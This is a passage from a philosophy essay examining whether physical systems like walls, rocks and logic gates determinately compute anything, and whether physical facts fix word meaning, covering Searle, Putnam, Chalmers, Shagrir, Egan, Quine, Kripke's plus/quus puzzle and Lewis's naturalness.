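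Searle's argument depends little on the wall example. He grants that a tighter definition of computation, which might require causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thinks syntax would still be relative to an observer. He argues that we might discover natural objects shaped like chairs, but none of them would function as a chair until someone treated it as one. Similarly, we might discover events in a brain that match the steps of a program, but they would not be a computation until someone interpreted them. So he thinks "the brain is a digital computer" lacks a clear sense, as "the brain is a book" does, rather than being false.

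Searle calls the idea that the brain interprets itself the homunculus fallacy, because it puts a little man in the head to read the symbols. Dennett had suggested replacing this little man with a team of stupider ones. One multiplies six by eight by getting others to add, those get others to handle binary digits, and the ones at the bottom only flip switches. Searle answers that something must still make the switch positions count as 0s and 1s, as users do for an ordinary computer, and that a brain has no user.

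Searle's argument depends mostly on the comparison with chairs, which is open to question. He accepts that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone thinks of them as pumps. If computing consists in having a certain causal organisation, it is more like pumping than like being a chair, and an observer can discover it. Searle's two conclusions are less independent than he supposes, because a definition of computing that excluded the wall by mentioning only causal relations would also make it something observers could discover.

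### Putnam's rock

Putnam had already argued more carefully for something like Searle's first conclusion, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof before criticising it. The proof concerns finite automata, which have a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, each leading to the other, and in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Putnam then considers any ordinary object that is open to outside influences, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07.

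1. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same at two different times.
2. Let s₁ be the set of all the complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Say that the rock is in state *a* when it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* when it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through *abababa*, which matches the automaton step for step. Given the laws of nature and the outside influences, each stage also leads to the next.

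We can group the minutes to fit any automaton, and the same method works for objects other than the rock. So if running the right automaton were enough for having a mind, a rock would have every possible mind. The argument has to change for automata that receive inputs and produce outputs, because a rock has no eyes or limbs. For these, Putnam argued that any object with the right outward behaviour realises every automaton with that behaviour. If so, a computational theory of mind can't distinguish creatures that behave alike but work differently inside, and it becomes behaviourism.

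### What a rock would have done

Chalmers objects that Putnam matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton. The automaton's rules also cover what would have happened in other circumstances, so the match must support these counterfactuals too. If the sunlight on the rock had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton had further states C and D that this run never reached, the rock would need corresponding states that would have led from one to the other.

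Chalmers then restores part of Putnam's result. Suppose the object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Each dial position can stand for a different starting state, and the clock takes the system through the steps that follow. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, counterfactuals included. If it also keeps a record of its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the object. With these additions, a device that prints zero whatever number it receives would implement a program that tests whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way.

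He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states have no parts. A *combinatorial state automaton* has states made of many parts, and its rules determine how the next value of each part depends on the present values of the others. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must interact as the rules require for every combination of values, including those that never occur. The rock and Searle's wall almost certainly don't meet these requirements. A system could meet them trivially if each part stored a record of the entire previous state, but with three parts it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it.

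*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) falls back on the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually goes through. Whether this matters depends on why anyone should care about the states it doesn't go through. Chalmers mentions a puzzle of Tim Maudlin's. Blocking a connection in an idle part of a machine makes some counterfactuals about the machine false but changes nothing that happens in it, and it seems odd that this could remove the machine's conscious experience. The puzzle is less troubling for meaning, because it isn't odd that what people mean by a word depends partly on how they would use it in situations they never meet.

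The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a diagnosis that doesn't depend on counterfactuals. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess because a suitable code translates its movements into good moves. If a program could find those moves just as fast without the waterfall as by translating its movements, the waterfall would contribute nothing. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, gives a simple version of this argument. By Putnam's method, the list 1, 2, 3 and so on implements any program, since we can pair each step with a number, but the pairing only lists the program's steps. Searle could reply that a mapping exists whether or not anyone works it out. But then everything with enough states matches WordStar, so we learn nothing about the wall from the match.

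Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reviews a 2024 book that adds to the definition the condition that the physical states must carry as much information as the computational states they stand for. A construction in the style of Chalmers's clock and dial violates this condition, so it counts only as a "weak" description. The book reserves "strong" for systems that an agent can also use for computing, such as ordinary digital computers. So users affect the strength of the description, but an object can compute without them, which Searle denied. Kersten finds it unclear how the new account relates to explanations in neuroscience and cognitive science.

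### Two gates

The claim that a wall or a rock runs a program relies on contrived groupings of its physical states. A less dramatic version of the problem arises in ordinary electronics without such groupings. One example is a gate with two inputs whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
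| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Someone who separates syntax sharply from semantics can use this example in support, because the two readings differ only in what the symbols stand for, as in the pq-system.

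In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, the philosopher Oron Shagrir (2022) describes a gate that is harder to accommodate. Its inputs and output can each be low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
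| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

High stands for 1 and low for 0 throughout. The gate computes AND if the middle voltage counts as low, and OR if it counts as high. This time the readings differ in which voltages count as the same symbol, so they differ in syntax. Searle had said that physics doesn't define "same symbol", and this gate supports him much better than his wall does, because each grouping is a simple cut in the range of voltages. In an earlier paper, Shagrir pointed out that such a gate meets Chalmers's conditions for implementing both functions. Aaronson's test can't decide between the readings either, because both codes are trivial.

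The ambiguity also arises in larger machines. The philosopher Ned Block describes a device that adds two binary digits. An AND gate computes the digit to be carried, and an exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, computes the other digit. Shagrir's version uses gates with three voltage levels. If the middle voltage is grouped with low, the device adds. If it is grouped with high, the device consists of two OR gates and doesn't add. He argues that for an automaton of any size, someone could build a machine that implements both that automaton and a different one with the same number of gates.

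Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations, as a computer does when it runs two programs. An observer may choose which one to describe, but each description is objectively true or false. This is a good answer to the claim that anything computes everything, but it doesn't determine which of the computations, if any, is the gate's own syntax.

### What selects a computation

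According to Shagrir, content determines which computation the machine performs. If the ambiguous machine is used to add numbers, we class it with other adding machines, including those that nobody could read as a pair of OR gates. If its owner gives it a task that depends on the OR reading, we class it differently. Its voltages are the same in both uses, so something else must determine how we class it, and Shagrir argues that this is what the voltages represent. If low and middle both stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the three-level gate computes AND. If middle stands for oranges too, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change the computation, because it depends only on which voltages have the same content.

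Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo deny that there is a choice to make between AND and OR, which they regard as descriptions that people add. For Dewhurst the gate's computation is what its table of voltages describes, and for Coelho Mollo it is the three-valued pattern in that table, whatever the physical levels are. This keeps meaning out of computation, but it also implies that a two-level sensor and a three-level sensor that both do their job by computing AND never perform the same computation. Dewhurst concedes that, at the extreme, his view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent.

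Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something selects which computation a system performs, but denies that content does. According to his summary of *Computation without Representation*, a computation's identity depends on functional properties, which a mechanistic explanation specifies by describing what the parts of a system do. We can interpret a computation, he thinks, but the interpretation isn't part of what makes it that computation. So if the three-level gate controls an arm that moves only when the output is high, the gate computes AND. Shagrir replies that the arm might also have three levels, moving strongly on a high output, weakly on a middle one and not at all on a low one. We would then have to decide whether a weak movement counts as a movement. A mechanist could look beyond the arm, for example at whether a weak movement is enough to grasp food, and Shagrir reports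 that some mechanists do appeal to the environment.

Frances Egan and Oron Shagrir recently disagreed about the same point. Egan's 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* treats the computations in brains as real and their cognitive content as a "gloss", a useful commentary that is not part of the theory. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir imagines two pressure sensors connected through a gate to an arm. In one arrangement, high voltages represent pressure and the arm responds to pressure on either side, which we explain by saying that the gate computes OR. In another, low voltages represent pressure and the arm responds only to pressure on both sides, and we say that the same gate computes AND. If content determines which function the gate computes, and content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the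 arrangements differ causally, in which voltages reach the gate and what the arm then does, and that facts about representation explain nothing further.

Egan seems right about this device, because an engineer could find out which voltage a pressed sensor sends without asking what the voltage represents. But on many materialist theories of content, a state represents pressure partly because pressure causes it. If one of these theories is true, the contents Shagrir appeals to consist of causal facts like the ones Egan cites, and the two disagree mainly about whether to call those facts semantic.

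Curtis-Trudel takes a middle position, on which a system has several computational identities only relative to different *labelling schemes*, or ways of assigning symbols to its physical states. Once the scheme is fixed, the system has just one identity. *Computation in Context* (2024) adds that the choice of scheme need not be arbitrary. Similarly, a train has a speed only relative to something else, but that speed is not made up. The analogy is less helpful for deciding which scheme is right for a brain, because the train's speeds relative to the platform and to a passing car are equally real.

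### A psychology with syntax and no content

Stephen Stich's theory in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) depends on syntax being entirely independent of meaning. Stich starts from Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, according to which someone with a belief has a sentence in the head, a brain state with both a grammatical structure and a meaning. He keeps the sentences but discards their meanings, because he thinks that what we count as the same belief depends on context and loose similarities, which makes it unsuitable for scientific laws. Suppose Alf eats an egg because he believes that eggs are wholesome, believes that this is an egg and wants to eat wholesome things. Stich's theory would assign Alf's brain states to formulas and give laws about the forms of those formulas. The formulas for the two beliefs would share a part, as the English sentences share "egg", but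 that part wouldn't mean *egg*.

In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) asks which of the many physical properties of Alf's brain are syntactic. A property isn't syntactic just because it isn't semantic, since the brain's chemical properties aren't semantic either. Fodor can answer that the syntactic properties are those through which meaningful states cause inferences and intentional actions. Stich can't give this answer, and Crane thinks he has only two ways to identify the syntactic properties without appealing to meaningful states.

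Stich could identify the states by the behaviour they cause, as everyday explanations do. But people greet a friend by waving, by saying "hi" or by punching him playfully on the arm. These movements have little in common physically, and in Crane's view they count as the same behaviour only because their causes share some content. A theory that classifies behaviour this way therefore relies on content, while one that describes only bodily movements can't replace everyday psychology.

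Stich could instead ignore everyday psychology and define the states by their causal relations alone. Crane compares this to finding a syntax in a railway. Engines and carriages combine into "well-formed" trains, and the timetable contains rules for what they do. But nobody thinks the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is a syntactic object. A causal structure with rules need not be a syntax, and Crane concludes that only semantics can distinguish the two.

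The argument about greetings is persuasive against anyone who wants to keep everyday generalisations while dropping content, but the railway example proves less. A train with ten carriages runs to the same timetable as a train with three, so how a train is put together hardly affects what it does. In a formal system, what happens to a formula depends on how it is built. For example, modus ponens applies to any string of the form "P ⇒ Q", however long its parts are. If brain states worked like that, they would differ from trains in a way that Stich could describe without mentioning meaning. But he would still have to say which brain states count as tokens of the same formula, and the three-level gate shows that causal structure doesn't always settle this.

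### If syntax depends on meaning

Crane grants that we can specify a syntax without a semantics for invented systems like the pq-system, where we stipulate which marks count as the same. The dispute is about brains and other things whose syntax nobody has stipulated.

If Shagrir is right that content helps to fix the syntax of such things, the second half of the bright line needs correcting too. If the three-level gate computes AND, its low and middle voltages must share a content, so a syntactic fact does settle a semantic one. It settles little, though, because the shared content could be apples or the number zero. Claim 4 then survives only in the weaker form that syntactic facts never fix *which* content a state has.

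Claim 3 is harder to defend. If materialism is true, physical facts fix the contents that help to fix the syntax, and not all of those facts can be syntactic. So a materialist who accepts Shagrir's view and holds that meaning is determinate has to look beyond syntax for the physical basis of meaning, perhaps to causal connections with the environment or to biological function. The dependence of syntax on meaning therefore removes a premise from the argument against materialism. It does cause a problem for theories that drop claim 4 and explain meaning by computation. Shagrir agrees with Piccinini that such a theory is circular unless it first explains computation without mentioning content.

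Searle's view has a similar effect on claim 3. If nothing has a syntax until someone interprets it, an uninterpreted brain has no syntax. Claim 3 would then imply that no physical fact about the brain bears on what its owner means, which materialists who believe in meaning have no reason to accept.

If Chalmers or Egan is right instead, physical things have a syntax that doesn't depend on meaning, and the first half of the bright line holds for brains too. But the example of the gates shows that a component's causal organisation can leave open which function it computes until we add facts about sensors, limbs and surroundings. Ellerman's Turing machine raised the same difficulty. Claim 3 is implausible unless those facts count as syntactic, but if they do, the gates no longer support claim 4. An opponent of materialism would need to show that even the broadest set of physical facts leaves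 meaning open. Saul Kripke suggested this when he asked what makes it true that someone means plus and not "quus", a function that agrees with addition in every sum the person has ever done.

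## Whether physical facts fix one meaning rather than another

Kripke's question belongs with arguments by W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam that meaning stays open however many facts we collect. None of the three was defending immaterial minds. Quine was a physicalist, Putnam was attacking a view about truth, and Kripke was presenting a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. But materialists have to answer them, because each philosopher describes rival meanings that fit some body of facts equally well. If those facts include everything physical, and some meaning is determinate, then materialism is false. If they leave out some physical facts, a materialist can look for the answer there.

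### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist working out an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether people agree. After enough trials, the linguist translates "Gavagai", as a one-word sentence, as "There's a rabbit". Quine has no objection to this translation, which might be wrong but is an ordinary guess from a sample.

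His doubts are about the word inside the sentence. The term "gavagai" might be true of rabbits, of rabbit stages (brief temporal segments of rabbits), or of undetached rabbit parts. It might even name the single scattered object that all the world's rabbits make up. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so people would agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the same situations whichever of these the term meant. Pointing doesn't settle the meaning either, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage and a part of one.

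The linguist could point to the same rabbit twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, gavagais apparently last longer than stages do. But the linguist also had to translate the expression for "is the same as", which can be translated in two ways.

| Foreign expression | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| the expression for sameness | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
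| the speaker's "yes" | this is the same rabbit as that | this is a stage of the same animal as that |

The answer is "yes" under either manual. Quine thinks linguists could extend both manuals to the whole language by making similar adjustments elsewhere. Both would then fit everything that speakers say or are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. The translations could differ in more than phrasing, since Quine thinks two translations of the same sentence might even differ in truth value. He gives no example of two complete manuals, because producing a second one would mean doing all the work of translation again. Linguists would choose "rabbit", on the principle that short words usually stand for conspicuous whole things. Quine considers this a sensible working rule but not a law about how people speak.

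Quine holds fixed only people's dispositions to speech, because he thinks we learn language entirely from what other people can observe. To the objection that a bilingual person's brain might contain the right translation, he replies that bilinguals may each have a private translation manual "somehow in his nerves", but that two of them could have incompatible manuals and still speak each language in just the same way. A materialist can accept this, because the two bilinguals differ physically, so their case is no evidence that meanings can differ without a physical difference. Quine's argument leaves meaning open only if facts about the brain and its history don't count. But it is still hard to say which facts about a brain would make its owner think about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

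### Swapping what words refer to

Quine's rival translations of "gavagai" all still involve rabbits, but Putnam's reinterpretations can link a word to unrelated things. From *Realism and Reason* (1977) onwards, he argued that we can reassign the reference of every word in a language without changing the truth value of any sentence.

Suppose the world contains only a cat named Tibbles, a mat and a cherry. Tibbles is on the mat, and only the cherry is red. Now apply a permutation, a one-to-one reshuffling of the objects, that sends Tibbles to the cherry, the cherry to the mat, and the mat to Tibbles. Then change what each expression refers to in the same way.

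| Expression | Ordinary reference | Reference after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | the cherry |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tibbles |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is a cat" | true of Tibbles | true of the cherry |
| "is red" | true of the cherry | true of the mat |
| "is on" | relates Tibbles to the mat | relates the cherry to Tibbles |

"Tibbles is on the mat" was true because "is on" referred to a relation that held between Tibbles and the mat. After the swap, "Tibbles" refers to the cherry, "the mat" refers to Tibbles, and "is on" refers to a new relation that holds between the cherry and Tibbles, so the sentence is still true. The cherry isn't on top of Tibbles, but "is on" no longer means being on top of something. "The mat is red" was false and is still false, because "the mat" now refers to Tibbles and "is red" is now true only of the mat.

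Every other sentence of the language also keeps its truth value. Simple sentences do because the names and the predicates have changed together. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" do because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Something is red" and "everything is red" do because the reshuffling uses each object exactly once. Three objects allow five such reshufflings, and the number rises very quickly with more objects.

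The swap might preserve truth only in the actual world. If Tibbles had been elsewhere, the reassigned sentence might still have been true. In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam avoided this problem by letting the new reference vary from one possible world to another. Suppose "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees in worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual reference. In all remaining worlds both words refer to quarks, and no quark is ever on a quark. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same worlds as before. So even a complete list of the circumstances in which each sentence is true doesn't fix what its words refer to.

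Putnam also used the unintended models that trouble arithmetic. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) restates his argument. Suppose our words are tied to the world only by the requirement that our total theory come out true. Any consistent theory is true in some model. If the world contains enough objects, we can match them one by one with the objects in the model and let our words refer accordingly. The theory is then true of the world, whatever else the world is like. Putnam concluded, against "metaphysical realists", that a theory that passed every possible test could not be false. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he did not himself accept that reference is radically indeterminate.

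Most people will object that we use the word "cat" because of cats, not cherries. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. The sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" belongs to our total theory, and we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Lewis has a good answer. The proposal is that words refer to the things that stand in the right causal relation to them, not merely that our sentences about causation should come out true. Similarly, a rope holds a boat to a pier whatever anyone means by "rope". Lewis concedes that Putnam can keep challenging the words in which anyone states the proposal and will never lose the debate, but he points out that this doesn't make Putnam right.

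So Putnam's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that only the truth of our sentences determines what our words refer to. But the argument leaves out some physical facts, and a materialist who explains reference by causes or biological function can appeal to them. This is harder for arithmetic, since numbers don't cause anybody to say anything.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so there is some such number for each of us. A friend asks for the sum of 68 and 57, and the person says 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus. In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider defines x quus y as x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and as 5 otherwise.

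| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

If the sceptic is right, someone who wants to keep using "plus" as before should answer 5. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild" but points out that it isn't logically impossible, so some fact about the person must make it false.

The person's past answers don't settle whether they meant addition or quaddition, because the answers agree with both functions. Nor does a rule learned at school, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, put them together and count the result. The sceptic can say that by "count" the person meant "quount", which means to count unless one of the two heaps had at least 57 members, in which case the answer is "five". A special feeling or mental image doesn't help either, because something would have to make it a feeling of adding rather than quadding.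 Appealing to the simplicity of addition doesn't help, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact.

The puzzle starts with past usage but extends to the present, because if nothing made it true yesterday that the person meant plus, nothing makes it true today. It also applies to thoughts. As Paul Boghossian observes, the argument uses only the idea that some state has a content, whatever sort of thing has it. Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and he does not endorse the sceptic's argument. On his reading, Wittgenstein accepts that there are no facts about what people mean and tries to save our talk of meaning without them.

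### Not knowing a meaning and there being no meaning to know

These arguments are about whether there is a fact as to what a word means, not just whether anyone can know it. Nobody knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, but he had some number of them. If the linguist's difficulty were like this, "gavagai" would have one meaning that the linguist couldn't discover. This would be no objection to materialism, which doesn't imply that anyone can discover every fact.

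Quine makes a stronger claim. The linguist may guess rightly or wrongly about the one-word sentence "Gavagai", but in choosing between the two manuals there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a later passage in which he says that where speech dispositions don't settle whether two expressions have the same meaning, the question has no determinate answer, "known or unknown".

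Kripke's sceptic reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants that the person has perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that might matter. If even such a person can't cite the fact that makes "plus" mean addition, the sceptic infers that there is no such fact. (Hannah Ginsborg, unlike most commentators, still reads the puzzle as one about knowledge.)

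This inference is weaker than it looks, because materialism requires that the physical facts fix what people mean, but not that anyone who surveyed those facts would recognise the meaning in them. Someone with a complete list of the positions of a country's atoms might never notice that the country was in a recession. So a materialist can say that the sceptic did survey the fact about meaning, but under a description that didn't mention meaning, though it's fair to ask the materialist which fact it was.

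### Dispositions and machines

The person had never added 68 and 57, but they were disposed to answer 125 if asked. That disposition is an obvious candidate for the fact that fixes what they meant. Dispositions cover cases that never arise, so they seem to distinguish plus from quus, much as Chalmers's counterfactuals distinguish a computer from a rock.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing them to the end, and nobody is disposed to give their sum. The sceptic can then redefine quus to agree with addition wherever the person is disposed to answer and to give 5 everywhere else, so the person's dispositions again fit both addition and quus.

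People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford entry's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what "plus" means for Smith, the word stands for a function whose value for 19 and 19 is 28, and the answer is right. A dispositional theory therefore fails as a theory of meaning, because it leaves no room for systematic mistakes.

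Someone might reply that the brain is an adding machine, and that the function it computes is the one its owner means. Kripke thinks that machines have both of these problems. Every actual machine is finite. A pocket calculator with eight digits shows an error message when asked to add 60,000,000 and 50,000,000. We can describe it as an adding machine that has run out of room, or as a perfect machine for a function that agrees with addition up to 99,999,999 and has no value beyond it. Real machines also break. If a worn gear makes one print 28 for 19 plus 19, we say that it has malfunctioned, but a machine built to omit the carry would behave in the same way. To call the output a malfunction, we need to know which program the machine was supposed to run, and neither its gears nor its behaviour tells us that. For a calculator we can consult the designer's intentions. A brain has no designer,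 and intentions have contents, which are what we wanted to explain. (Some materialists think that natural selection can take the designer's place.)

### Idealising the speaker

Physicists often describe what things would do in ideal conditions, and perhaps we can do the same for people. *The Individual Strikes Back* (Blackburn 1984) compares arithmetic to fragility. A glass is fragile in infinitely many possible places, including on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before anyone got it there. Similarly, what a person means by "plus" might depend on the answer they would get by repeating the procedures they are disposed to use as often as necessary.

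Boghossian replies that the two cases differ. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass. But to imagine someone adding numbers of any size, we must give them a brain as big as the universe, and we can't learn anything about the actual person from what such a creature would say. With a brain that big, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that the actual person could be world champion.

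This objection is strong if the person has to hold the whole sum in mind, but people who add on paper don't. To add 68 and 57, they add 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, so the sum is 125. Each column requires only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes 200 cases, and a competent adult is disposed to get every one right. Longer numbers need more paper and time but not a larger brain. The person would die before finishing most sums, but the glass would also decay on its way to Alpha Centauri. So Blackburn's comparison seems to survive, as long as we apply it to the steps of the procedure and not to whole sums.

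The procedure also answers the original version of the puzzle, because it never checks whether a number has reached 57. A person or machine that quadded would need an extra part to make that comparison and print 5. Two systems with the same past answers could therefore differ inside, and anyone who opened them could find the difference. A mechanism works whether or not anyone reads it, whereas an instruction must mean something before anyone can follow it. This is a reply to the sceptic who says we could misread the mechanism as an instruction to quadd, as Kripke did with counting.

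This reply has two limits. First, it doesn't exclude a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to write down. The mechanism has no part that would print 5 for those numbers, but it would also wear out before printing their sum. Second, the procedure applies to numerals, so we can learn from it how the person transforms marks but not what the marks stand for. The same problem arises for Ellerman's Turing machine, which computes different functions under different codes. To solve it, a materialist would have to add facts about how the person uses numerals to count sheep or pay for apples.

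To allow for mistakes, Jared Warren (2020) uses a different idealisation. He proposes that a person means addition if, in normal situations, they are stably disposed to give the sum. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with their thinking, and the disposition is stable if their share of wrong answers tends towards zero as they do more sums. Neither definition mentions meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that someone could have this disposition but mean a quus-like function, and so be answering wrongly, which means that Warren must exclude infinitely many such functions without assuming that the person means addition.

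That objection is demanding. Warren proposes that meaning addition consists in having this disposition, and if it does, nobody with the disposition means something else. Chemists who identify water with H₂O don't have to rule out, one by one, the other liquids that H₂O might be. Warren's critics need an actual case in which his theory gives the wrong result. Smith, who forgets to carry when sober and well rested, may be one. Warren's definition doesn't imply that Smith means addition, though most of us would say that Smith does. Henry Jackman recommends looking at more than one disposition, which helps here. If Smith counted two piles of 19 coins, got 38 and then took back the answer 28, we'd have good reason to call 28 a mistake, but not if Smith insisted on 28 and thought that the extra coins were irrelevant.

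### Properties that are easier to mean

The sceptic can still use functions that differ from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that nothing about the speaker will exclude these functions, because meaning depends partly on what the speaker is thinking about. He calls a property natural if it marks a real similarity among things. Green things resemble one another in a way that "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards, do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis counts mass and electric charge among the perfectly natural properties.

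Lewis adds that natural properties are more eligible to be what people mean. There are many ways to assign contents to someone's brain states so that the states cause the behaviour the contents would make reasonable. Some of these assignments are absurd, because a strange desire can make up for a strange belief. Lewis proves this for a simplified model of belief and desire. The correct assignment fits well and also gives the person reasonable attitudes towards fairly natural properties. Addition isn't perfectly natural, but quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition treats small and large numbers differently. So people mean addition by default. They can mean quaddition, but they have to go out of their way to do so, for example by deciding to tease philosophers.

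Lewis applied the same idea to Putnam a year later. Cats form a much more natural class than things that are cherries in some worlds and quarks in others. The idea works less well for Quine's rabbits, since Lewis admits in a footnote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible" than rabbits. He accepts moderate indeterminacy and thinks a sensible realist should too.

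Lewis thinks this is still materialism, because we learn from physics which properties are the most natural, and the others are natural to the degree that we can define them briefly in terms of those. Even if naturalness isn't itself physical, that doesn't threaten supervenience. Green is presumably more natural than grue in every possible world. If so, two physically identical worlds can't differ in naturalness, so naturalness can't make them differ in meaning.

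Boghossian doubts that the idea extends from properties to functions. Similarity among green things has to do with causes and laws, and it isn't obvious what would make one function on numbers more natural than another. Critics also complain that we know what we mean without comparing how natural the candidates are. That complaint is less serious, because people know that they are thirsty without knowing which brain state makes it true. Another worry is that Lewis gives the speaker too small a role, since the structure of the world determines the meaning. But on his account, it determines the meaning only from among those that already fit what the speaker does and would do. James Shaw has recently defended a version without Lewis's metaphysics, on which we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue from our clearly correct answers.

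I think Boghossian's objection is the one that matters, and I don't think anyone has fully answered it. But the sceptic needs the difference between plus and quus to lie only in our descriptions, and the carrying procedure gives some reason to doubt that, because a machine that quadds needs an extra part however we describe it.

### Why one ought to say 125

Even if a materialist found dispositions that matched addition exactly, Kripke thinks that something would still be missing. On a theory of dispositions, a person who means addition *will* answer 125. But Kripke says that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive", and that the person *should* answer 125, even if they are tired and don't. None of the replies so far explains where the "should" comes from.

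Philosophers disagree about whether meaning creates duties that a theory of meaning must explain. Everyone accepts that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "plus" means addition, "68 plus 57 is 125" is true and "68 plus 57 is 5" is false. Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, deny that duties follow from this. On their view, someone who says "5" as a joke, or to mislead a rival, says something false but breaks no rule of meaning. They ought to have said "125" only if they wanted to tell the truth. If these philosophers are right, a theory that correctly identifies the true answers leaves nothing about correctness unexplained. Daniel Whiting replies that the duties exist but other considerations can override them, as they can override the duty to keep a promise.

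Even if Whiting is right, materialists face the same difficulty with moral duties, which are also hard to find among physical facts. Yet most philosophers who believe in moral duties think that two worlds alike in every other way must have the same ones. An opponent of materialism would have to show that duties about words are different in this respect.

Some readers take Kripke's demand to be about justification. A person who answers "125" to "68 + 57" isn't guessing, and a bare disposition to say "125" seems to make the answer a reflex. Ginsborg proposes that someone who means addition is disposed to give certain answers and takes them to be appropriate, without first having grasped a rule that makes them so. She treats this appropriateness as basic. Critics reply that the sceptic can ask the same question again, because a pattern of answers that people consider appropriate may still fit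 more than one function.

### Meaning as a basic fact

If every attempt to explain meaning in other terms fails, perhaps meaning addition by "plus" is a state of its own kind, which we can't define by dispositions, feelings or anything else. Kripke quickly dismisses this view as desperate. He says it leaves the state "completely mysterious", since we can't conceive of a finite state of mind that nobody could interpret in a quus-like way.

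Several philosophers think Kripke too quickly dismissed the idea that meaning is irreducible. Colin McGinn points out that the sceptic needs the premise that facts about meaning reduce to other facts, and never defends it. Boghossian argued in 1989 that Kripke needed to show that irreducible meanings are objectionably strange, and hadn't. John McDowell rejects the assumption that makes such a state look mysterious, which is that whatever is in a person's mind is like a sign that needs an interpretation before it can apply to anything. That interpretation would then need another, and so on without end, so McDowell concludes that understanding a word can't in general be a matter of interpreting it.

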